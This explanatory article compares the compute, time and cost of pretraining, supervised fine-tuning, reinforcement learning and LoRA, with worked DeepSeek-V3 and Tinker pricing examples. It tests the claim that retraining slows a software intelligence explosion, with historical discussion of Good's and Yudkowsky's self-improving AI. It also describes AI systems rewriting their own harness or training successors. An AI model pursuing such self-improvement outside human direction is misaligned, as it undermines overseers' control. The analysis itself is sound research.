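# The cost and speed of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

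## What does it mean to say that a new AI model takes months to train?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its abilities come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its output is useful. Developers don't write instructions for each ability. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the network learns from a very large body of text. Shorter stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then adjust the same weights further.

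If AI systems come to do most of the research that produces better AI systems, progress might speed up sharply. A common objection is that it cannot speed up very much, because each improved system must first be trained, and training is slow. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on this objection, puts the training time for a leading model at about three months. Whether the objection holds depends on which stages of training an improvement needs.

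### Weights, and the stages that change them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights normally stay fixed while this happens. If a user tells a chatbot something new, the chatbot can use it for the rest of the conversation, but only because the words are still in the text the model is processing.

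Training adjusts the network's weights. In pretraining, the network takes a stretch of real text and computes probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the actual next token and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. It repeats this on more text, trillions of tokens for a large model. If the text includes a guide to income tax with the sentence "You must file your return by 31 January," a network that gives "January" a high probability there has learned a fact about tax. To predict well across all the text, it also has to learn grammar, arithmetic, some law and much else. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but tends to continue documents when the user wanted help. Given a question about filing deadlines, it may respond with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the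 web.

Continued pretraining applies the same training process to an existing base model, using different text. A firm that wants a model for accountants might train a base model to predict the next token in tens of thousands of pages of tax statutes and rulings. Many models don't go through this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations instead of the documents used in pretraining. Each demonstration pairs a request with the reply the developer wants, such as a client's muddled question about travel expenses and an accountant's clear answer. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. This mostly changes how the model responds to requests. It can also teach the model new facts, though developers rarely rely on it for that.

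Reinforcement learning trains the model without showing it an example answer. The model fills in a practice tax return many times, a program checks each total against the correct one, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A human judge, or another model that imitates human judgements, can also score the attempts. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up most of what developers call post-training. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, but developers often alternate between the two.

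All of these stages change the same weights, so even a small fine-tuning job gives a model new weights. The claim that "new weights take months" is therefore false as stated. It has to mean that *materially better* weights take months, and anyone who claims this has to show which stages can produce them.

### The AI that rewrites its own code

The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than language models, and some of the best-known predictions about how fast such a machine would improve were about a different sort of machine. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better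 machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

In Good's argument, machines design later machines rather than rewrite their own code. He does consider a machine that changes itself, in answer to a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its own replacement, but that machine improves by acquiring new equipment. He also assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain an artificial neural network, which would learn by positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. He proposed that the artificial neurons carry tiny radio transmitters and receivers. The accuracy of their tuning would represent the strength of a connection, or its weight, and reinforcement would improve the tuning. For 1965, this is a fair sketch of a system that gets its abilities from training.

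The idea of an AI that rewrites its own code comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) proposed "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, defines the term more narrowly, as an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. In the 2002 paper, this ability grows gradually. At first the system can only do what an optimising compiler does, which is make code run faster without changing what it computes. Later it understands what a piece of code is for, and can invent and test new algorithms. Eventually it has a concept of intelligence that it can trace down to its own source code and stored data.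 Humans have nothing like this access to themselves because, as Yudkowsky remarked, they can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons.

His later post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, has the clearest example. Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with algorithm X, and someone asks it to write a better one. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI itself runs on X. If it succeeds, it can put the new algorithm into its own code and use the better memory to look for the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared the difference to reinvesting interest. A bond whose owner spends the interest returns a total of *y* = *m·t*, which is linear in time *t*. If the owner reinvests the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *m·y*, which gives the exponential *y* =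 e^(*m·t*).

He did not think anyone could solve such an equation for a real AI, and he allowed that the loop might stop producing gains, just as an optimising compiler that recompiles itself gets faster only once. But he expected a rapid local jump in capability at some point in AI's development, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

The equation has no term for the delay between finding an improvement and being able to use it. In the memory example, that delay hardly needs modelling, because it is just the time needed to swap one piece of code for another. Yudkowsky described this as rewriting one's source code "in RAM", the computer's working memory.

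A language model does not fit this picture well. Its source code is short and mostly describes how to combine inputs with weights, layer after layer. An AI could rewrite that code to make the model run faster, but the model's knowledge of tax law, for example, is spread over billions of weights. For the most part, nobody, human or AI, can open the file of weights, find the part that retrieves memories and write a better one by hand. (Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, may in time change this.) Rewriting the training code doesn't help much either, because a better training method makes no model smarter until somebody trains a model with it. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, another wiki entry, says that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed to do so. A reader who commented on *Hard Takeoff*,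 Yudkowsky's post of the following day, objected that he seemed to expect AI to be mostly "written in the code", an objection that was right about the systems developers went on to build.

The feedback loop remains even though each round of improvement requires a training run instead of a code swap. An AI that helps train a better successor is still improving the system that does the improving, which is what Yudkowsky thought was new.

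Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, gives a separate reason to expect slow progress. He argues that minds, like cities, are vast structures of interdependent parts, and that both improve mainly by getting many details right, since nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once. If he is correct, good improvements are hard to find, whether a mind consists of code or of weights. The argument about training time concerns what happens after someone has found an improvement, so evidence about the length of training runs cannot settle Hanson's objection.

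### The premise as three claims

The reply assumes that an AI cannot improve itself quickly because materially better weights take months to train. This assumption can be called the training-time premise. Forethought's 2025 note treats it as an objection to a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from AI systems improving AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. The premise contains three claims.

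1. A material improvement in an AI requires new weights.
2. Materially better weights require a training run on the scale of pretraining.
3. A run on that scale takes months.

If all of these claims are true, every material improvement takes months. The reasoning is valid, so the argument can fail only if a claim is false, and one false claim is enough. Refuting the argument would remove one reason for thinking that AI can't improve quickly, but it would not show that AI will.

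Claim 1 is doubtful if AI systems can get materially better without changing their weights. Developers can put the same model inside a better harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, gives it tools and controls when it tries again. For example, a model that adds unreliably gets better at tax returns when it is connected to a calculator. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts an AI's changes to its own harness among the feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, alongside loops that run through pretraining and fine-tuning. This partly fits Yudkowsky's picture, because a harness is ordinary source code that an AI can read and rewrite. It is unclear how far such gains can go before the fixed weights become the limit.

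A fine-tuning or reinforcement learning run that produced a materially better model with a small fraction of pretraining's compute would undermine claim 2, because it would show that better weights do not require a run on the scale of pretraining. A reasonable reply is that the later stages may only bring out capabilities the model gained in pretraining, so a developer who keeps working on one base model would eventually run out of gains. Only evidence from actual models can settle this. Forethought's 2025 note lists better prompting and better tool use as gains that need no retraining, and adds fine-tuning only with a "perhaps".

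Fast updating counts against claim 3, or at least against its use in the argument. A training program can save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, at any moment, and a developer can deploy that copy while training continues. A long run could therefore deliver slightly better weights every few days, even though saying that it "takes months" suggests that nobody benefits until the end. But for much of a pretraining run that starts from nothing, the checkpoints are worse than the model already in service, so this method helps mainly when training starts from weights that are already good.

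Whether claim 2 is true depends on what counts as a "material" improvement. If any measurable gain counts, the claim is false, since almost every competent fine-tuning job makes a model better at something. If only a gain as large as the gap between two generations of base models counts, the claim is nearly true by definition. Neither definition makes the claim worth testing. A more useful one counts an improvement as material when it makes the AI noticeably better at the work of improving AI, because that would keep the loop going. Running experiments with fewer mistakes would qualify, but a politer tone would not.

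### Compute, wall-clock time and money

Claim 2 is about compute and claim 3 is about wall-clock time, but people who call training "expensive" may mean compute, time or money. Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Wall-clock time is the time from the start of the run to its end. The cost in money includes chips and electricity, but also staff, data and failed experiments, and a published price for a model may cover only the chips for the final run.

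An invented example shows how training time, compute and cost can change separately. If a job uses 1,000 chips for 90 days, it takes 2.16 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the job costs $4.32 million. With 2,000 chips and no waste, it would finish in 45 days with the same compute and the same bill. In practice, the chips have to exchange results, so doubling their number usually cuts the time by somewhat less than half and raises the bill slightly. Using a cheaper chip lowers the bill without changing the amount of arithmetic.

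Reinforcement learning can be slow even when it needs little arithmetic. If a practice task takes an hour because the model has to write a program, run it and wait for the result, adding more chips won't produce the first score in less than an hour. A hundred such rounds, each starting from the weights that the last one produced, take more than four days. The cost of training can also depend on more than arithmetic. Paying accountants to write several thousand example answers may easily cost more than the chip time needed to train on them.

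For the same reason, a job that uses a small share of pretraining's compute does not necessarily take a small share of its time. If it used the chips equally well, a fine-tuning job with one per cent of the compute of the 90-day run would finish in under a day on the same 1,000 chips, but would take 90 days on ten.

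## What determines the compute and time each stage of training needs?

How long a training run takes depends on how much arithmetic it needs and how quickly its chips do that arithmetic:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Real jobs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time fetching data from memory and waiting for one another. The formula also works only if the chips can split the work, which is true for pretraining up to a very large scale but only partly true for reinforcement learning (RL).

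### Six operations per weight per token

When a network processes a token, it multiplies an incoming number by each weight and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so one pass through a network with *N* weights takes about 2*N* FLOP per token. This is called the forward pass, and it is the only computation a chatbot needs to write a reply.

Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each weight would change the error in the prediction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, explain why this costs twice as much. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two of the same size in the backward pass. One gives the effect of the layer's weights on the error, which the training program needs in order to adjust them. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which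 it needs in order to carry the calculation back to the layer before. The backward pass therefore costs about 4*N* FLOP per token, and training on *D* tokens costs

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this rule to compare models of different sizes, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still describes the split into 2 and 4 as the convention. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention needs more compute as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, ignored it because it typically took less than 10 per cent of the total compute, but its share can be much larger in long texts.

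### The arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful test because the company published most of the numbers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active weights do arithmetic, so

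*C* ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the chip's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, or about 3.56 × 10^18 per hour. At that speed the run would have taken 923,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million for pretraining, which implies that the chips averaged about 35 per cent of their peak speed. Divided among the company's 2,048 chips, the reported GPU-hours come to 54 days.

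*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a utilisation of about 39 per cent. Most of the gap comes from attention, which the simple rule leaves out. The paper includes it and gets 250 billion FLOP per token, while the simple rule gives 222 billion. With 250 billion, the published GPU-hours also imply 39 per cent. The simple rule was therefore off by about an eighth, which is accurate enough for comparing stages.

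Epoch AI calculated a third figure for the same run, 23 per cent, in an early analysis of DeepSeek's models. It is lower mainly because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster, and Epoch AI divided by the chip's 8-bit peak. Epoch AI also assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek used. With the right version, the figure would be about 17 per cent. The GPU-hours are the same in every case, so a utilisation figure means little without the peak used to calculate it.

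Supervised fine-tuning follows the same rule with far fewer tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Epoch AI estimated that one supervised stage used 6.4 billion tokens and went through them twice. That comes to 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining. (Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, also skips most of the weight calculation in the backward pass.)

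### What reinforcement learning adds

In RL the model has to write its own training text. Suppose it generates *G* tokens in total. Generation is a forward pass for each token, so it costs 2*NG*. If a second model with *S* active weights reads and scores every rollout, that adds 2*SG*. If a program checks the answers, the cost in chip time is usually small. Then the training program learns from a fraction *k* of the tokens at the usual 6*N* each, since it normally repeats the forward pass to recover intermediate results that generation did not keep. Altogether,

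*C* ≈ 2*NG* + 2*SG* + 6*NkG*.

The fraction *k* is often below one. A common family of methods scores several attempts at the same task and trains the model towards those that beat the group's average. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, none beats the average, and developers often discard the group. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, mentions an earlier method that generates rollouts for three times as many prompts as each update uses. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the original model over the rollouts to stop the trained one from drifting too far, which adds another 2*N* per token to the compute.

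A hypothetical reinforcement learning run on DeepSeek-V3 makes 1,000 updates to the weights. For each update, the model attempts each of 500 prompts 16 times, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. It therefore generates 80 million tokens per update and 80 billion in total. A scoring model of the same size reads every attempt, and the developer discards half of them.

- Generation costs 2 × 37 billion × 80 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP.
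- Scoring costs the same again.
- Training on the remaining 40 billion tokens costs 6 × 37 billion × 40 billion ≈ 8.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

The total, excluding attention, is about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of pretraining compute. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its record of earlier tokens to save memory, which requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that attention requires about as much compute as all the other work once roughly 5,000 tokens precede the new one. In this run, that would about double the compute needed for generation and bring the total to 0.8 per cent.

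RL's small share of training compute reflects the developer's choices. RL compute doubles if the developer doubles the number of updates, the rollouts per update or the length of each rollout. Epoch AI estimated that the first RL stage behind R1 used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of pretraining. It assumed 8,000 updates, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and 4,000 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek's paper had not stated the number of questions or attempts, so Epoch AI took them from the company's earlier work and called this its biggest source of uncertainty.

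### Why an RL FLOP costs more

These totals count arithmetic, but developers pay for chip time, and RL does less arithmetic per chip-hour. To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu use a utilisation range of 0.15–0.35 for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, they use 0.05–0.20 in the main text of their article and 0.01–0.10 in the appendix that describes the simulation, without explaining the difference. All of these ranges are assumptions rather than measurements. At the geometric mean of each range, an RL FLOP costs about 2.3 times as much as a pretraining FLOP using the main text's figures, and about seven times as much using the appendix's.

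At $2 per GPU-hour, the invented run would cost:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Share of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining GPU-hours | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (as in pretraining) | 17,000 | 0.6% | $34,000 |
| 20% | 29,000 | 1.1% | $58,000 |
| 10% | 58,000 | 2.2% | $116,000 |
| 5% | 116,000 | 4.4% | $233,000 |
| 1% | 582,000 | 22% | $1.16 million |

Utilisation is low mainly because of the time spent reading weights from memory. In pretraining the whole text already exists, so a chip can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. A model writing a rollout generates one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch every active weight and use it in just two operations. An H800 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At two bytes per weight, generating a single rollout would use about a third of 1% of the chip's peak computing speed.

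Developers avoid much of this by generating many rollouts together, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. In tests reported in *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), each rollout ran at half the speed of a rollout running alone when 256 shared an engine (a copy of the model running on its own chips), so the engine produced about 128 times as many tokens in total. But each rollout has its own record of earlier tokens, which takes up memory and which the chips must reread for each new token. Even a well-tuned system writes tokens more slowly than it reads them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip node.

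The batch also shrinks as rollouts finish. In runs traced for *BatchGen* (2026), the last few rollouts took 30–80 per cent of the generation time, while most chips were idle. Gholipour and colleagues found engines idle for 17–57 per cent of the time.

Olmo 3's RL run provides a check on the size of the penalty. If the program trains on every rollout once, training needs three times the arithmetic of generation, 6*N* against 2*N*. Yet for the 32-billion-weight model, the developers gave 20 nodes to generation and only 8 to training. The training nodes would then have done about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per chip as the average across all 28 nodes. The developers suspected that the training nodes were also set up badly, so the penalty relative to a good pretraining run was probably larger. This is compatible with either of Denain and Wu's ranges, but makes it harder to agree with Epoch AI,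 which dismissed a utilisation of about 5 per cent in RL as unrealistic in its earlier analysis of R1. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models' energy use, likewise found that generation dominated both the time and the energy of RL.

### How far more chips can shorten pretraining

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 chips, but it could have been faster with more chips. Zhao and colleagues describe a network design that could connect up to 16,384 chips, and attribute the much smaller number used to "policy and regulatory constraints". If utilisation had stayed the same, 16,384 chips would have finished the run in under a week. Utilisation would have fallen somewhat, because each chip would have had less work to do between exchanges of data.

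Those exchanges are unavoidable because each step of pretraining needs the updated weights from the step before. In each step, the program processes a batch of text, combines the results and updates the weights. For most of DeepSeek's run, a batch held about 63 million tokens and a step took about 20 seconds, so the whole run had roughly 240,000 steps. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes how to divide the work within a step. Chips can take different pieces of text, different layers, different slices of a layer's matrices or, in a mixture-of-experts model, different experts. These methods require different amounts of communication. Chips that split the text share results only once per step, while chips that split a matrix must do so after every one or two multiplications.

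A larger batch lets a run use more chips in parallel and finish in fewer steps. Beyond the critical batch size, however, extra text in a batch adds little to each update, so the run needs more text in total to reach the same quality. A rule from Zhang and colleagues (2024), quoted by Epoch AI, would put this size at about 27 million tokens for a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's, less than half the batch DeepSeek used. The rule comes from much smaller models and may not hold for larger ones. If it does, DeepSeek could not have shortened the run much by enlarging the batch alone.

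Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far developers can push all of these methods together. For a run of three months on hardware of 2024, Epoch AI's summary of their work puts the point where utilisation starts to drop at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some 6,000 times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. With faster growth in batch size, it moves to about 3 × 10^30. At about 2 × 10^31, a run becomes impossible however many chips the developer buys. This "latency wall" exists because a message between chips takes some minimum time. If a network has *n* layers, with two matrix multiplications in each, and every multiplication ends with a message in both the forward and the backward pass, a step cannot take less than

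4 × *n* × (time per message).

Epoch AI assumes that each message takes nine microseconds. For DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, this gives a minimum of about two thousandths of a second per step, or nine minutes for all 240,000 steps. That is thousands of times shorter than the 54 days that DeepSeek took, but no real cluster could come near it, because the chips would spend almost all their time moving data.

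### Why developers still train for months

If more chips make a run shorter, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many chips for a short time and fewer chips for a long time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the longest run that makes sense for a developer who buys its own chips. Suppose that it wants the best model by a deadline *T* and starts training at time *S*. A later start allows it to use better chips and methods, which improve at a rate *g*, but leaves less time to train. The useful compute per dollar is proportional to

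e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*).

This is largest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best length for a run is one divided by the rate of progress.

With the estimates available in 2022, the limit on the length of a training run was 3.6 years when only better hardware was counted (*g* = 0.281 per year). Including better algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, which is the basis for the article's headline limit of 14–15 months. Including growing budgets as well reduced it to 6.5 months, but the limit is 10.2 months in a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, in which the developer can add new chips during the run.

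Epoch AI has since revised the estimate using a faster rate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, and now puts the limit at about 9 months, with a range of roughly 6 to 14. It also found that the training time of leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around 2027.

These are upper limits, beyond which a longer run stops being worthwhile, and they don't set a minimum. They shrink as progress speeds up, so if *g* doubles, the best run is half as long. The calculation may not apply at all to a developer that rents its chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that such a developer has good reason to wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on far more chips, if the cloud company has enough to spare.

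Pretraining therefore takes months largely because of how many chips a developer has and what it finds economical. This weakens the third claim of the training-time premise, that a run on the scale of pretraining takes months, but only for developers who can get many more chips. Other developers still need months.

### Rollouts that more chips cannot shorten

In RL, a model generates each rollout one token at a time, so adding chips does little to speed up the longest one.

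Gholipour and colleagues give two lower bounds on the generation time in each update: the total work divided by the number of engines, and the time taken by the longest single rollout. In every workload they tested, the longest rollout set the limit. In one workload, the median rollout took 5 seconds, but one in a hundred took 86 seconds or more. Giving the scheduler the exact length of every rollout in advance, so that it could distribute them as well as possible, changed the generation time by no more than 0.2 per cent.

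Suppose the longest rollout in each update of the invented run has 30,000 tokens and the model generates 50 tokens per second. Generation then takes ten minutes per update, or almost seven days for 1,000 updates, not counting scoring and training. The run needs 0.6 per cent of pretraining's compute but takes at least an eighth of pretraining's 54 days. On all 2,048 chips, that time comes to 341,000 GPU-hours, and utilisation is only 1.7 per cent. With 512 chips, generation would still take about a week but use a quarter of the GPU-hours. Some of RL's low utilisation therefore comes from using more chips than the rollouts can keep busy.

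Ten minutes is a reasonable assumption. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of rollouts usually takes 15–20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take 10–14 days. Epoch AI estimated that R1's 8,000 updates would take seven to eight days, assuming an average rollout of 4,000 tokens generated at 50 tokens per second. That estimate is too low if each update has to wait for the longest rollout.

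In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) concluded that parallel compute (more rollouts in each update) and sequential compute (more updates) are not interchangeable, much as a larger batch cannot replace steps indefinitely in pretraining. Their experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. More rollouts per problem helped as the compute budget grew, but only up to a point. In one set of runs, going from 512 rollouts per problem to as many as 2,048 brought no further gain.

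There are better ways to save time, but each has a drawback. Asynchronous training updates the weights while slow rollouts are still running, so the model later learns from text that an older version wrote. If training accepts rollouts up to two updates old, three updates can share each ten-minute wait, and the minimum time for the invented run falls from seven days to a little over two. But rollouts from an old version are less reliable for improving the current one, so developers limit how old rollouts can be. Gholipour and colleagues also moved rollouts between engines and stopped the slowest ones once enough attempts at the same task had finished. This cut generation time by 24–34 per cent with no loss of reward over 300 updates, but the model learns less from its longest attempts.

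The model can also write each rollout faster. Several chips can share the arithmetic for one token, but they then have to communicate for every token. *BatchGen* spreads the last rollouts over idle chips in this way, and with lower-precision arithmetic it saved 5–10 per cent of generation time. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the network between DeepSeek's chips limits each rollout to about 67 tokens per second, and that a much faster network could in theory allow about 1,200. At that speed, the ten-minute rollout would take 25 seconds. They also report that guessing an extra token ahead and then checking it made generation 1.8 times as fast. Faster generation would help much less with tasks in which the model spends most of its time waiting for a program to run.

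## How cheap are fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation?

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the waiting that slows RL, because the example answers already exist. But if it adjusts all the weights, it needs as much arithmetic per token as pretraining, so it needs little compute overall mainly because it uses few tokens.

### What a small job costs

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of these is the company's own Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model from July 2026. It has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them per token, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens.

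Suppose an accounting firm has 10,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each and trains Inkling on the whole set three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed training on Inkling at $5.61 per million tokens, so the job would cost $168. Pretraining Inkling used 1.5 million times as many tokens, which would have cost $252 million at the same price.

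Tinker's price per token is not especially low. It is about 14 times the cost of renting chips for the same computation, which would be about 40 cents per million tokens at $2 per GPU-hour and the 35 per cent utilisation of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

The same job would cost between $12 and $960 on other models:

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Price per million training tokens | Cost of 30 million tokens |
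|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.40 | $12 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.50 | $45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $123 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $168 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $960 |

Inkling 2 Small has 22 times as many weights as Qwen3.8-27B but costs just over a third as much to train, partly because it uses fewer weights per token. The price for Kimi K3.1 Pro is for training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Choosing that option for Inkling doubles its price. These prices don't include writing the training examples, and a developer who is unsure of the right settings may have to run the job several times. Together AI's *Pricing* describes a similar system, in which the company charges for every token processed, including repeat passes through the data.

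RL costs more on the same service because the model has to write many attempts. If it makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems, averaging 1,000 tokens per attempt, it writes 320 million tokens. Tinker charges $4.68 per million tokens to generate them with Inkling and $5.61 per million to train on them, so the total would be about $3,300. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, it would be about $33,000.

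### How LoRA works

Tinker does not adjust all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

in its place, where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices and training changes only those two. (In practice, the program also multiplies *BA* by a constant.)

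Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the developer chooses a rank of 16. Then *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. *A* reduces the layer's 8,192 input numbers to 16. *B* turns those 16 back into 8,192 numbers, which the model adds to the normal output of *W*. The number of weights in each case is:

- *W*: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864
- *A* and *B* together: 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

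The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so adding it can change every number in *W*, but each row of *BA* is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of *A*. LoRA therefore works well only if a useful change to *W* can take this form.

*B* starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W* to get a new set of ordinary weights, or keep *A* and *B* in a separate file called an adapter.

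### What LoRA saves

The largest saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning commonly takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), eight for running averages that the optimiser uses to choose the size of each change, and four for a more precise copy of the weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that comes to 112 GB. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) likewise puts the requirement at over 100 GB. With LoRA, the frozen weights need only two bytes each, or 14 GB in total, and only the small matrices need gradients, running averages and more precise copies. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives 16–20 GB for LoRA and over 60 GB for full fine-tuning. Its figure for full fine-tuning is lower than 112 GB, probably because it assumes less precise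 numbers.

LoRA's lower memory use can determine whether a small developer is able to train a model. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes RL with LoRA on a single chip with 48 GB of memory, which is too little for full fine-tuning. For a large model, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it.

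Adapters are also small enough to store and send easily. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 90 MB, compared with 16 GB for the whole model.

LoRA saves much less arithmetic. Full fine-tuning does three large multiplications with each matrix for each token, and LoRA removes only the one that calculates how to change *W*. It still needs the forward pass, and it must still carry the error back through the frozen weights to calculate how to adjust the small matrices in earlier layers. For a square matrix with *n* rows and an adapter of rank *r*, the number of multiply-add pairs per token falls from 3*n*² to 2*n*² + 6*nr*. In the example above, it falls from 201 million to 135 million, a saving of about a third, although LoRA trains 256 times fewer weights.

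LoRA saves a smaller share of the computation in RL than in supervised fine-tuning because it doesn't make generating rollouts any faster. If a program checks the answers and the model trains on every token it generates, LoRA cuts the arithmetic from 8 operations per weight per token to 6, or by a quarter. It cuts the total time by less than a quarter because generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

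### When LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning

Early comparisons disagreed about how much worse LoRA performs than full fine-tuning. QLoRA, a 2023 version by Tim Dettmers and colleagues that compresses the frozen weights to save more memory, matched full fine-tuning on a test of general knowledge. Other researchers found that it did worse on a broader set of tasks. HackerNoon's *LoRA's Limitations in Code and Math Tasks*, which reprints part of the 2024 paper "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", reviews these results and agrees with the studies in which LoRA did worse.

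Thinking Machines Lab tried to find out which conditions make the difference by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. For each, it tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. For supervised fine-tuning, it used one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, and measured how well the models predicted the text.

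High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to small adapters running out of capacity. They keep learning after that, but learn less from each further example. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, found much the same pattern in tests with 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Most ranks matched full fine-tuning throughout, but ranks 1 and 4 started to fall behind at 30,000.

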